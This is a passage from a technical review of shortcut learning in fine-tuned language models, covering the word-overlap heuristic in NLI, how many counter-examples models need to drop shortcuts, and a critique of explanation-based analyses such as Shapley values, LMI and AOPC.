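McCoy and colleagues also counted 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut, so it gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs with complete overlap. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs by their count. The expected number of any type of pair in a random sample is therefore the sample size times that type's count, divided by 392,702. (Few-shot samples take equal numbers from each label, but MNLI's labels are about equally common, so this makes little difference.)

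| Pairs with complete overlap | In all of MNLI | Expected in 48 pairs (K = 16) | Expected in 1,536 pairs (K = 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the shortcut | 2,158 | 0.26 | 8.4 |
| Contradict it | 261 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Contradict it, without the negation pattern | 128 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

About 97% of the 48-pair samples and 36% of the 1,536-pair samples would contain no counter-example. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 contradicting pairs in MNLI instead of 261, probably because they treated details such as punctuation or repeated words differently. With their count, a 48-pair sample would contain 0.09 counter-examples on average and a 1,536-pair sample would contain 2.8, which is still very few.

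The top row is more surprising. About three quarters of the 48-pair samples would contain no pair with complete overlap of either kind. Yet in Kavumba and colleagues' few-shot experiment, described in the previous section, 48 MNLI pairs were enough to make RoBERTa-large answer "entailment" for nearly everything in HANS. The model is unlikely to have learned this from pairs like those in HANS, because its sample probably contained at most one.

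### Does the shortcut come from partial overlap?

Alternatively, the model may learn from pairs with partial overlap. If entailments in the sample tend to share more words than other pairs do, the model can learn that more overlap makes "Yes" more likely. It would then tend to answer "Yes" on HANS, where the overlap is extreme. A related rule, answering "entailment" if the hypothesis adds nothing new to the premise, would have the same effect.

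Utama and colleagues didn't vary the amount of overlap in their few-shot samples, so they can't confirm this. Tu and colleagues came closest to testing it, using a full-sized training set. They ranked MNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs by overlap, removed increasing numbers of them starting with the highest overlap, and fine-tuned several models on the remaining data. Accuracy on HANS kept falling as they removed more pairs. After they removed 6.4% of the data, about 25,000 pairs, most of the models were close to 50%. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. Only 727 of the removed pairs had complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap must also have discouraged the models from using the shortcut.

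A result from Rajaee and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They took a BERT model already fine-tuned on MNLI and trained it further on 66,000 pairs that were hard for a simple model. This raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS to 55.9%. When they left out the 6,350 non-entailments with at least 80% overlap, accuracy still reached 51.1%. But the model had already been trained on those pairs in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it had never been trained on them.

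Their few-shot samples with balanced overlap are more relevant. With 16 examples per label, a balanced sample has about eight non-entailments with complete overlap, while an ordinary sample has 0.03 on average. Balancing also removes most of the link between partial overlap and the label. BERT still got most of the non-entailment half of HANS wrong, which suggests that this link doesn't fully explain the shortcut.

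With 64 balanced examples per label, BERT predicted "entailment" for 69.8% of the HANS pairs where that is right and 64.9% of the pairs where it is wrong. Balancing changed how often BERT predicted "entailment", but BERT still barely distinguished the two kinds of pair. The counter-examples were evidence against the shortcut, but BERT had not learned a better rule. How many counter-examples a model needs therefore seems to depend on how easily it can learn the intended rule.

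### Features that are easy or hard to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this idea with two features of a sentence: an intended feature, which always determines the label, and a shortcut feature, which usually accompanies the intended one. At first, every training sentence had both features or neither, so either feature predicted the label perfectly. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the data with counter-examples, which had the shortcut feature without the intended one.

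To measure how easily a model can extract a feature, they used minimum description length (MDL). Suppose the sender of a message has to transmit, block by block, whether each sentence in a long list has the feature. Before each block, a classifier trains on the blocks already sent and predicts the next one. Good predictions save bits, so the total cost is

$$\text{MDL} = -\sum_{j}\log_2 p_{j-1}(\text{labels in block } j)$$

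where *p*ⱼ₋₁ is the classifier trained on all the earlier blocks. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. Dividing the shortcut's MDL by the intended feature's MDL gives the relative extractability of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier one.

The first experiment trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the sequences (still 200 of them) were counter-examples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the sequences were counter-examples.

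Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained models on 2,000 generated sentences to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In one task, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counter-example, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. For each of 20 pairs of intended feature and shortcut, they found the smallest share of counter-examples that gave a nearly perfect score (an F-score above 0.99).

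The easier the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counter-examples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the intended feature was clearly easier, models learned the right rule with no counter-examples.

These correlations are a little less impressive than they look. For the grammar tasks, Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature's MDL by training a classifier to separate counter-examples from sentences with both features. This is almost the same skill that they then tested, so we should expect some correlation. They also note that they haven't shown whether making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it.

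Still, similar results have been found in other settings. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes image experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which models usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled answers.

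This plausibly explains the word-overlap shortcut in NLI. Lovering and colleagues note that other researchers recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, but checking whether the same words occur twice is probably much easier. Counter-examples are also rare. By McCoy and colleagues' count, they make up only 0.07% of MNLI, less than the smallest non-zero share that Lovering and colleagues tried.

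### More pre-training reduces the number needed

Pre-training might affect how many counter-examples a model needs by teaching it which features exist, or by teaching it which ones to prefer. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated these two effects. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on roughly 30 billion.

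Each model was fine-tuned on 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had its main verb in the "-ing" form and also contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. A score of 1 meant the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 meant it always followed the surface feature.

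Warstadt and colleagues first checked whether the models could learn each feature when there was nothing to confuse it with. Nearly all could, but models pre-trained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the linguistic features. They left out the combinations that failed, so a preference for the surface feature couldn't simply mean that the model was unable to learn the linguistic one.

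They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of each training set with counter-examples to the surface rule. With 10,000 training sentences, that comes to 10, 30 or 100. The linguistic rule began to win at these points:

| Words of pre-training | Counter-examples among 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
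| About 30 billion | mixed results even with none |

So the models learned to recognise linguistic features long before they learned to prefer them. Even RoBERTa-base often chose the surface feature when there were no counter-examples. The choice also depended on which surface feature was on offer. Most models ignored sentence length, but they were strongly drawn to whether a sentence was in title case. (The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of pre-training data, because Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets.)

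RoBERTa-large was pre-trained on as much text as RoBERTa-base, but it still picked up the word-overlap shortcut from a few examples. A possible explanation from Warstadt and colleagues is that NLI requires combining grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world, and that a preference for such a complex feature should take more data to develop than a preference for a verb ending.

### A few hundred added examples

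McCoy and colleagues showed that extra training data can overcome the shortcut. When they added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. They did not establish how many pairs are needed.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 counter-examples. Their most effective method took an MNLI sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and swapped its subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled each such pair of sentences neutral, added the pairs to MNLI, and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each set size.

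On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, BERT scored 53% with 101 added examples and 100% with 405. About 400 examples, or 0.1% of MNLI, therefore fixed the error they illustrated. Across all the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, accuracy rose from 28% without added examples to 73% with 1,215. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

Min and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT lacked the necessary grammar or had it but didn't apply it to NLI. Training on examples with swapped subjects and objects also improved accuracy on sentences containing prepositional phrases, from 41% to 89% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". If BERT lacked the grammar, examples of one construction shouldn't help much with others, so this result suggests that BERT already had much of the grammar and that training on MNLI had done little to make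 BERT use it.

Accuracy on the passive pairs in HANS, however, was only 13% with 1,215 swapped examples, and 1% with the same number of examples about passives. BERT may not have learned passives well, or the examples may have been badly chosen. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help at all, so showing the model that word overlap is sometimes misleading wasn't enough.

The number of counter-examples needed also varies between tasks. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% with all 11,990 training examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and a swap of two words is harder to notice in a long question. QQP has only 247 natural counter-examples of this kind, which may be why RoBERTa-large reached only 39.5% on PAWS after training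 on QQP, compared with 77.1% on HANS after training on MNLI.

An ordinary few-shot sample will almost never contain this many counter-examples. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI, a random sample would need about 15,000 pairs to contain ten counter-examples, and about 600,000, more than MNLI has, to contain 400. The comparison is rough, since Min and colleagues added their examples to a large dataset from which BERT was already learning the rest of the task. But it suggests that a somewhat larger random sample won't solve the problem.

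### Which feature wins in newer models

A more recent experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to study confounded features on a larger scale. In one case, the researchers fine-tuned it to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, without saying which difference mattered. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language rather than by whether they contained code.

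They repeated this with 37 features, which made 663 usable pairs, and trained on both possible combinations of each. The results were consistent enough to give each feature a single strength, like a chess rating. Strengths calculated from the other pairs predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases. Language and odd spellings were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn something else that happened to go with lying in its training data.

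This partly supports the idea that models use whatever is easiest to extract. A feature's strength closely followed how much it changed the network's activations in simple linear classifiers that read those activations, but the relationship was much looser in fine-tuned models. Ease of extraction measured this way therefore explains only some of what models learn from fine-tuning.

The researchers also added counter-examples and found that the effect depended on their number, not their share of the training data. This would help explain why BERT still relied on the overlap shortcut after training on the balanced few-shot samples. Eight of the 48 pairs contradicted the shortcut, which is a large share but may be too few examples. In another test, the researchers added a whole group of passages that separated the two features, such as English code labelled as code. The models then handled the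 remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases, and usually failed when the shortcut feature was much stronger. AI wrote most of the experiment's code and nobody reviewed it in detail, so the smaller findings are tentative.

### More spurious data doesn't always do more harm

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* that accuracy often, but not always, falls as the share of training examples that fit a shortcut rises. They trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern. These patterns included an irrelevant date in the correct answers to questions about a document, and arithmetic problems whose answers were always between 1 and 5.

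They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) shows it a good and a bad answer to the same question and makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses good and bad answers, but doesn't need them in pairs. They trained 162 models to cover every combination of model, dataset, method and share.

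The largest drop came in a document task where every preferred answer in the misleading examples was "no answer". On the arithmetic tasks, accuracy was often about the same at 90% as at 10%, or slightly higher. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic but worse on most of the document tasks, scoring roughly 30–34% against 40–48%.

These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the HANS experiments. A method can score higher at both 10% and 90% misleading data because it is better at the task, without relying any less on the pattern. A model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly, so accuracy may not show that it learned the pattern. Shuieh and colleagues also had no comparison with 0% misleading data. Their results do show that the share of misleading examples poorly predicts the damage when the task and the type of pattern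 vary.

### A shortcut from 250 examples among 940,000

Developers normally turn a pre-trained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on a mixture of many datasets, and a small part of the mixture can create a shortcut. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced one in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all of its training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples ask when somebody invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The right response is to point out the mistake.

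These examples fit two rules, one that rejects false claims and one that rejects questions worded like this. Tülu 3 learned something close to the second rule. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it.

Murray and colleagues then varied how many of these examples, and how many similar questions about true inventions, they used in training. Removing these examples or adding questions about true inventions made the models less likely to reject true facts. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so they could lose the shortcut without losing the intended behaviour.

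The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users in general. When Murray and colleagues left out the rest of that dataset, models rejected fewer true facts overall. The number of counter-examples needed may therefore depend on what else the model is trained to do, as well as on how many examples fit the shortcut.

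## Explaining predictions to see which words a few-shot model uses

Most of the experiments so far could only detect a shortcut that the researchers already suspected. Post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training and show which parts of an input drove a prediction, may help because researchers can produce them without having a particular shortcut in mind. For example, a model that calls a film review negative because of a comma, rather than a word like "terrible", has probably not learned anything about the task.

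Chen and colleagues applied this idea to few-shot fine-tuning in 2022. They concluded that models gain accuracy by relying on stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and shallow patterns such as word overlap, so a good few-shot score can be misleading. Several of their conclusions depend on details of the method.

### The models and the data

They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base directly, without templates, on between 0.01% and 1% of a training set, and also tested both models without any fine-tuning. For each of three tasks, they trained on one dataset and tested on both that dataset and a second one:

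- Sentiment: film reviews from IMDB, then reviews from Yelp.
- NLI: SNLI, then MNLI.
- Paraphrase identification: QQP, then TwitterPPDB, which contains pairs of texts from Twitter.

These are BERT's average accuracies over five runs on the first two tasks:

| Share of training set | IMDB reviews used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI pairs used | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 49.7% | 49.9% | 0 | 35.3% | 33.0% |
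| 0.01% | – | – | – | about 55 | 48.5% | 34.8% |
| 0.05% | 9 | 60.3% | 61.6% | about 275 | 63.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.1% | about 20 | 70.8% | 67.1% | about 550 | 69.1% | 38.3% |
| 0.5% | about 100 | 84.7% | 88.2% | about 2,750 | 77.6% | 55.4% |
| 1% | about 200 | 85.5% | 89.1% | about 5,500 | 80.3% | 58.8% |

BERT fine-tuned on film reviews did just as well on Yelp, but BERT fine-tuned on SNLI transferred poorly to MNLI, where it was still close to guessing after about 550 training pairs. RoBERTa did better with 1% of the data (90.3% on IMDB, 85.4% on SNLI and 70.5% on MNLI), but its accuracy still fell by about 15 points from SNLI to MNLI. Accuracy doesn't show which features of SNLI the models had picked up, so we have to use explanations to find them.

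### Scoring the words in one prediction

A simple way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how much the prediction changes. This fails when several words convey the same information. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one of the three adjectives leaves the other two, so the prediction hardly changes and all three look unimportant.

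Shapley values deal with this. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, adapted them to explain classifiers. In the case of text, imagine adding the words to an empty input one at a time and noting how much each word raises the probability of the label when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

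$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\left[v(B_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(B_i(O))\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of words, *O* is an order, *Bᵢ*(*O*) is the set of words that come before word *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) is the label's probability when the model is given only the words in *S*.

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.5 with neither "great" nor "superb" in the review and 0.9 with either or both. Whichever word is added first raises the probability by 0.4, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a score of 0.2. The two scores add up to the total change of 0.4, as Shapley values always do. If "not" and "good" make the prediction negative only when they occur together, each also gets half of the effect.

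The words in a 20-word text can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so researchers take a random sample of orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that in the worst case it takes about 65,000 samples per feature to bring 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. In their tests, though, about 1,000 usually gave a reasonably small error. Each sample requires two runs of the model, so 1,000 samples per word takes half a million runs for a 250-word review. Chen and colleagues don't report how many samples they took. To save computation, they explained predictions for only 1,000 random test examples from each dataset.

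### From single predictions to a list of words

They then kept the ten highest-scoring words from each review, or the top six from each sentence pair, and pooled them into one long list. Each entry in the list carries the label that the model predicted for that text. To find the words most closely tied to a label, they calculated the local mutual information (LMI) between a word *e* and a label *y*:

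$$\text{LMI}(e,y) = p(e,y)\cdot\ln\frac{p(y\mid e)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor is the share of all entries that pair this word with this label, so it is larger for more frequent pairs. The second compares how often the word's entries carry the label with how often all entries do.

For example, suppose the pooled list has 1,000 entries, and 30% of them come from reviews that the model called negative. "The" and "terrible" might compare like this:

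| | "the" | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the list | 60 | 10 |
| Entries with the label "negative" | 40 | 10 |
| *p*(*e*, *y*) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| *p*(*y* given *e*) | 0.67 | 1 |
| LMI | 0.04 × ln(0.67 / 0.3) = 0.032 | 0.01 × ln(1 / 0.3) = 0.012 |

"The" scores well above "terrible", even though a third of the entries for "the" come from positive predictions and none of those for "terrible" do. "Terrible" would need 27 entries, all from negative predictions, to overtake "the".

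LMI favours frequent words by design. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), whose formula Chen and colleagues follow, uses it to find common phrases strongly linked to a label, because ranking by *p*(*y* given *e*) alone favours rare ones. But LMI can favour frequent phrases too strongly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) ranked two-word phrases in SNLI's training data by their LMI with "contradiction". "In the" came first, although only 42% of its occurrences carry that label, compared with a third expected by chance. "Nobody is" came sixth, although all 1,784 of its occurrences are in contradictions.

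Román Jaimes replaces the word's share of entries with the logarithm of its count with the label, which moves "nobody is" to the top. In the example above, this would nearly close the gap between "the" (2.95) and "terrible" (2.77), but "the" would still score higher.

### Measuring how the lists change

To compare whole lists instead of top words, Chen and colleagues divided each LMI score for a label by the sum of all the scores, and treated the results as a probability distribution over words. They measured the distance between two such distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

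$$\text{KL}(P,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the original model to see how much its use of words had changed. They also compared it with LMI scores calculated from the words in its training examples, to see how closely it followed the patterns in those examples.

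LMI is negative for any word that occurs with a label less often than expected, so it can't be used directly as a probability. In the example above, "the" has an LMI of about −0.015 with "positive". Replacing negative values with zero can also cause a problem, because the KL divergence is infinite if *Q* gives zero to a word that *P* doesn't. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they handled these cases, so small differences between their KL figures don't mean much.

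### What BERT used in film reviews

Before fine-tuning, BERT's top entries for "positive" on IMDB were mostly punctuation and the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of an input, along with "movie", "film" and "plot". Its top entries for "negative" looked almost random and included "we", "capitalism", "lynch" and the word fragment "zog".

Training on nine reviews raised accuracy from 49.7% to 60.3%, but the top entries for "negative" were still common tokens that don't indicate an opinion. With 0.5% of the data, or about 100 reviews, the top entries were words that do, such as "bad", "worst", "terrible" and "boring" for negative reviews and "great", "good" and "love" for positive ones. On Yelp, the same model's lists included "rude" and "friendly", which people use more often to describe waiters than films. This suggests BERT was drawing on knowledge of word meanings from pre-training,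 not only on phrases from its 100 reviews.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain from nine reviews doesn't have a reasonable basis. But the test set has almost 25,000 reviews, half of them positive, so a ten-point gain is far too large to be noise. The model must have used something that contained some information about whether a review was positive.

One possibility is that some common tokens differ between good and bad reviews. The list for "negative" at 0.5% includes "not", "no" and "t", which is left over when BERT splits "don't" and "isn't". The other possibility is that the list leaves out the useful words. A model might recognise "dreadful", "tedious", "clumsy" and a hundred similar words, each too rare to get a high LMI.

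Common tokens also have more chances to enter the list. A long review might contain fifteen commas, and sampling error could put any of them in the top ten. So even with random importance scores, the pooled list would contain many common tokens, and LMI would tend to rank them first. Chen and colleagues don't report results for random scores, which would have shown how much of the list comes from frequency alone.

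### Where the initial bias comes from

The untrained models gave nearly the same answer to everything. To measure this, Chen and colleagues defined the prediction bias (PB):

$$\text{PB} = \left|\frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1 + T_2} - \frac{D_1 - D_2}{D_1 + D_2}\right|$$

*T*₁ is the number of predictions for the label the model predicts most often, and *T*₂ is the number for the label it predicts least often. *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of test examples whose true labels are those two. PB is 0 if the model's predictions have the same balance as the data. It is 1 if the data are balanced and the model always predicts the same label, and it can approach 2 if the data are unbalanced.

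Before fine-tuning, BERT had a PB of 0.97 on IMDB, meaning it labeled about 98.5% of the reviews positive. RoBERTa labeled all of them positive. PB generally fell as the number of training examples grew, and on IMDB both models had a PB of 0.05 or below with 0.5% of the data.

A fall in PB doesn't always mean that a model has learned to tell the labels apart, though. RoBERTa's PB on TwitterPPDB fell from 1.62 to 0.38 after training on about 36 pairs of questions from QQP, and its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 81.1%. But 18.9% of the pairs in TwitterPPDB are paraphrases, so a model would get exactly the same four figures if it switched from calling every pair a paraphrase to calling every pair a non-paraphrase.

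With three labels, PB also leaves out the one in the middle. A model that divides its predictions 49%, 49% and 2% has a PB of about 0.92 on balanced data, close to that of a model that always predicts the same label.

The initial bias that Chen and colleagues describe as a property of pre-trained models more likely comes from the classifier head. They took their models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Training and fine-tuning*, loading BERT for classification adds a "randomly initialized" head. Chen and colleagues don't describe any other procedure for the tests without fine-tuning, so the head was probably still random.

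A random head can easily favour one label. Write **h**, the vector that the head receives, as **m** + **d**, where **m** is the average vector over all inputs and **d** is what distinguishes this input from the average. If **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the head's weights for two labels, the difference between their scores is

$$(\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2)\cdot\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2)\cdot\mathbf{m} + (\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2)\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

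The first term is the same for every input. If the vectors have a lot in common, **m** is large compared with **d**, and the first term usually determines the answer regardless of the text.

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, studied this effect mainly in untrained networks but also found it in pre-trained image models. When they gave three such models new, randomly initialized heads for separating cats from dogs, the models were biased before any fine-tuning, and a deeper head made the bias stronger.

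The template results from Utama and colleagues support this explanation. RoBERTa-base with a template, and therefore no random head, scored 48.2% on MNLI before any fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' untrained version, which had a random head, scored 33.2%, the exact share of contradictions in their test set. So the pre-trained network contained some useful information about the task, but the random head couldn't use it.

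### How a lopsided model distorts the word lists

The initial bias also affects the LMI scores. If BERT labeled only 1.5% of the IMDB reviews negative, then about 15 of the 1,000 explained reviews got that label, and the list for "negative" has about 150 entries. A rare word that appears in one or two of these reviews can get a high score, which would explain "capitalism" and "lynch".

The list for "positive" instead favors common tokens. When 98.5% of entries are positive, the logarithm in the LMI formula can't exceed 0.015. All tokens that never appear with "negative" get this maximum, so their order depends only on frequency. The formula would therefore put common tokens at the top for "positive" and odd ones at the top for "negative" even if the model relied on different tokens.

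RoBERTa is an even more extreme case. If every prediction has the same label, then *p*(*y* given *e*) and *p*(*y*) are both 1, so the logarithm and every LMI score are zero. Chen and colleagues still report KL divergences from the original RoBERTa, but their published formula can't produce these figures.

This casts doubt on another of their conclusions, that models adjust to different labels at different times, starting with the labels they rarely predicted before. After training on nine IMDB reviews, BERT's KL divergence from the original model was 2.26 for "negative" and 0.45 for "positive". But the original distribution for "negative" comes from about 15 reviews, and a distribution based on so little text would probably differ a lot from any other.

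The gap was much smaller on SNLI, where BERT's initial predictions were less skewed towards one label. With 0.05% of the data, the divergence was 0.58 for entailment, 0.60 for contradiction and 0.47 for neutral, the label BERT had favoured at first.

The models may still have learned the labels unevenly. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on balanced artificial data and found that those with a strong initial preference for one class had very different accuracy on the two classes early in training. But the favoured class varies from one random start to the next. If the same thing happened in BERT, it could have adjusted to "positive" first with another random head. Repeating the experiment with several heads would show whether the order depends on the labels or on chance.

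### Stop words can matter in sentence pairs

For BERT fine-tuned on 0.5% of SNLI, the top words for entailment included "and", "is", "a", "man", "there" and "people", and those for contradiction included "the", "in", "at", "sitting" and "playing". Chen and colleagues count stop words as unrelated to the task. That is reasonable for most stop words in film reviews, but much less so for NLI, where small words often decide the answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" differ only in "was" and "by".

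On MNLI, the same model's top words for contradiction included the negation words "not", "no", "don" and "didn". On QQP, the top words for non-paraphrases included "what", "how" and "why". "How do people learn chess?" and "Why do people learn chess?" are different questions, so a good model should use these words.

But a model can also misuse them. For example, a model that predicts contradiction whenever "not" occurs in the hypothesis is using the word as a shortcut instead of comparing it with the premise. "Sitting" may be a similar shortcut, since Román Jaimes found that 59% of the occurrences of "is sitting" in SNLI are in contradictions. SNLI has enough of these cues that models can score well above chance without seeing the premise.

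A list of important words doesn't distinguish between these two uses. A better test would be to add "not" to the premise too, so the sentences no longer disagree, and see whether the model still predicts contradiction.

### Why single words can't reveal overlap

The evidence for word overlap comes from the comparison with the training data. These are the KL divergences between the words that mattered to BERT on SNLI and the words in its training examples:

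| SNLI pairs used | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 55 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| about 275 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| about 550 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| about 2,750 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| about 5,500 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Entailment has the lowest divergence at about 550 pairs and above, and the same is true for RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues say this confirms that models use word overlap to predict entailment.

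The figures don't support that conclusion, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and LMI scores each word separately. Pooling the words also discards which sentence each one came from. Suppose a model predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The important words might be "dog" and "runs" in one pair and "child" and "sings" in the next. Over 1,000 pairs, the importance would be spread across whichever words the sentences happened to share, and no particular word would need a strong link to entailment. The list might therefore show little sign of overlap even if the model relied on it entirely.

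A low divergence could also come from a different shortcut. According to Román Jaimes, the people who wrote SNLI's entailments often replaced something specific with something general, such as "An animal is outside" for a dog running in a field. General words are therefore a cue for entailment, and "there" and "people" on BERT's list would fit this pattern. This cue can suggest entailment even when low word overlap suggests otherwise, since "An animal is outside" shares no words with "A dog runs in a field".

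The pattern also disappears on MNLI, where BERT trained on 1% of SNLI had a divergence of 0.76 for entailment, 0.69 for contradiction and 1.14 for neutral. The overlap shortcut doesn't depend on particular words, so if low divergence were a sign of it, the pattern should have appeared on MNLI too.

Chen and colleagues may well be right that their models used word overlap, because tests on challenge sets such as HANS show this shortcut directly in other few-shot models. But Chen and colleagues' explanations of their models' predictions add little to that evidence.

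Shapley values could in principle do better. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first calculate an interaction for every group of features, which is the part of the effect that appears only when those features occur together. They then divide each interaction equally among its members to get each feature's score. The interaction between a word in the premise and the same word in the hypothesis would be useful for studying overlap, but a list of single-word scores no longer contains it.

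The comparison between IMDB and Yelp is similarly ambiguous. The words that influenced the models' predictions on Yelp were mostly closer to the IMDB training data than the words that influenced predictions on IMDB itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may be applying shallow patterns from film reviews to reviews of other businesses. But "great" and "worst" mean much the same in both, so the patterns learned from IMDB may also be valid on Yelp. BERT scored 88.2% on Yelp with 0.5% of the data, which suggests that they often were.

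### Do the scores reflect what the model used?

All of this assumes that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually used. Chen and colleagues compared four explanation methods with a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It deletes the most important words one after another and records how much the probability of the predicted label falls:

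$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{U+1}\left\langle\sum_{u=1}^{U} p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x_{\setminus 1\ldots u})\right\rangle$$

Here *x* without words 1 to *u* is the text after deleting the top *u* words, and the angle brackets mean an average over all test examples. If a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.6 after one deletion and 0.3 after two, the AOPC for *U* = 2 is (0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. Chen and colleagues deleted up to ten words.

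Sampled Shapley values won by a wide margin. The other methods were integrated gradients, which add up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one, attention weights from the network's last layer, and learned word masks. This table gives the score for Shapley values and the best score among the other three:

| Model | IMDB | SNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
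| BERT, Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| BERT, best other method | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa, Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, best other method | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

However, they ran this test only on models fine-tuned with 1% of the data. Their most striking claims are about models with nine training examples or none, where the explanations may be much less reliable. Removing a word may only slightly change the probabilities of a model that has learned very little. The differences between the words' effects are then small, and sampling error can easily change which words rank in the top ten.

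AOPC also tends to favour methods that work by deleting words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed this with BERT on short film reviews. They compared three explanation methods, which remove words in different ways, and then changed how AOPC removes words:

| Explanation method | AOPC: delete words | AOPC: replace with likely words | AOPC: replace with padding |
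|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes one word at a time | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Averages over likely replacements | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| Replaces other words with padding | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

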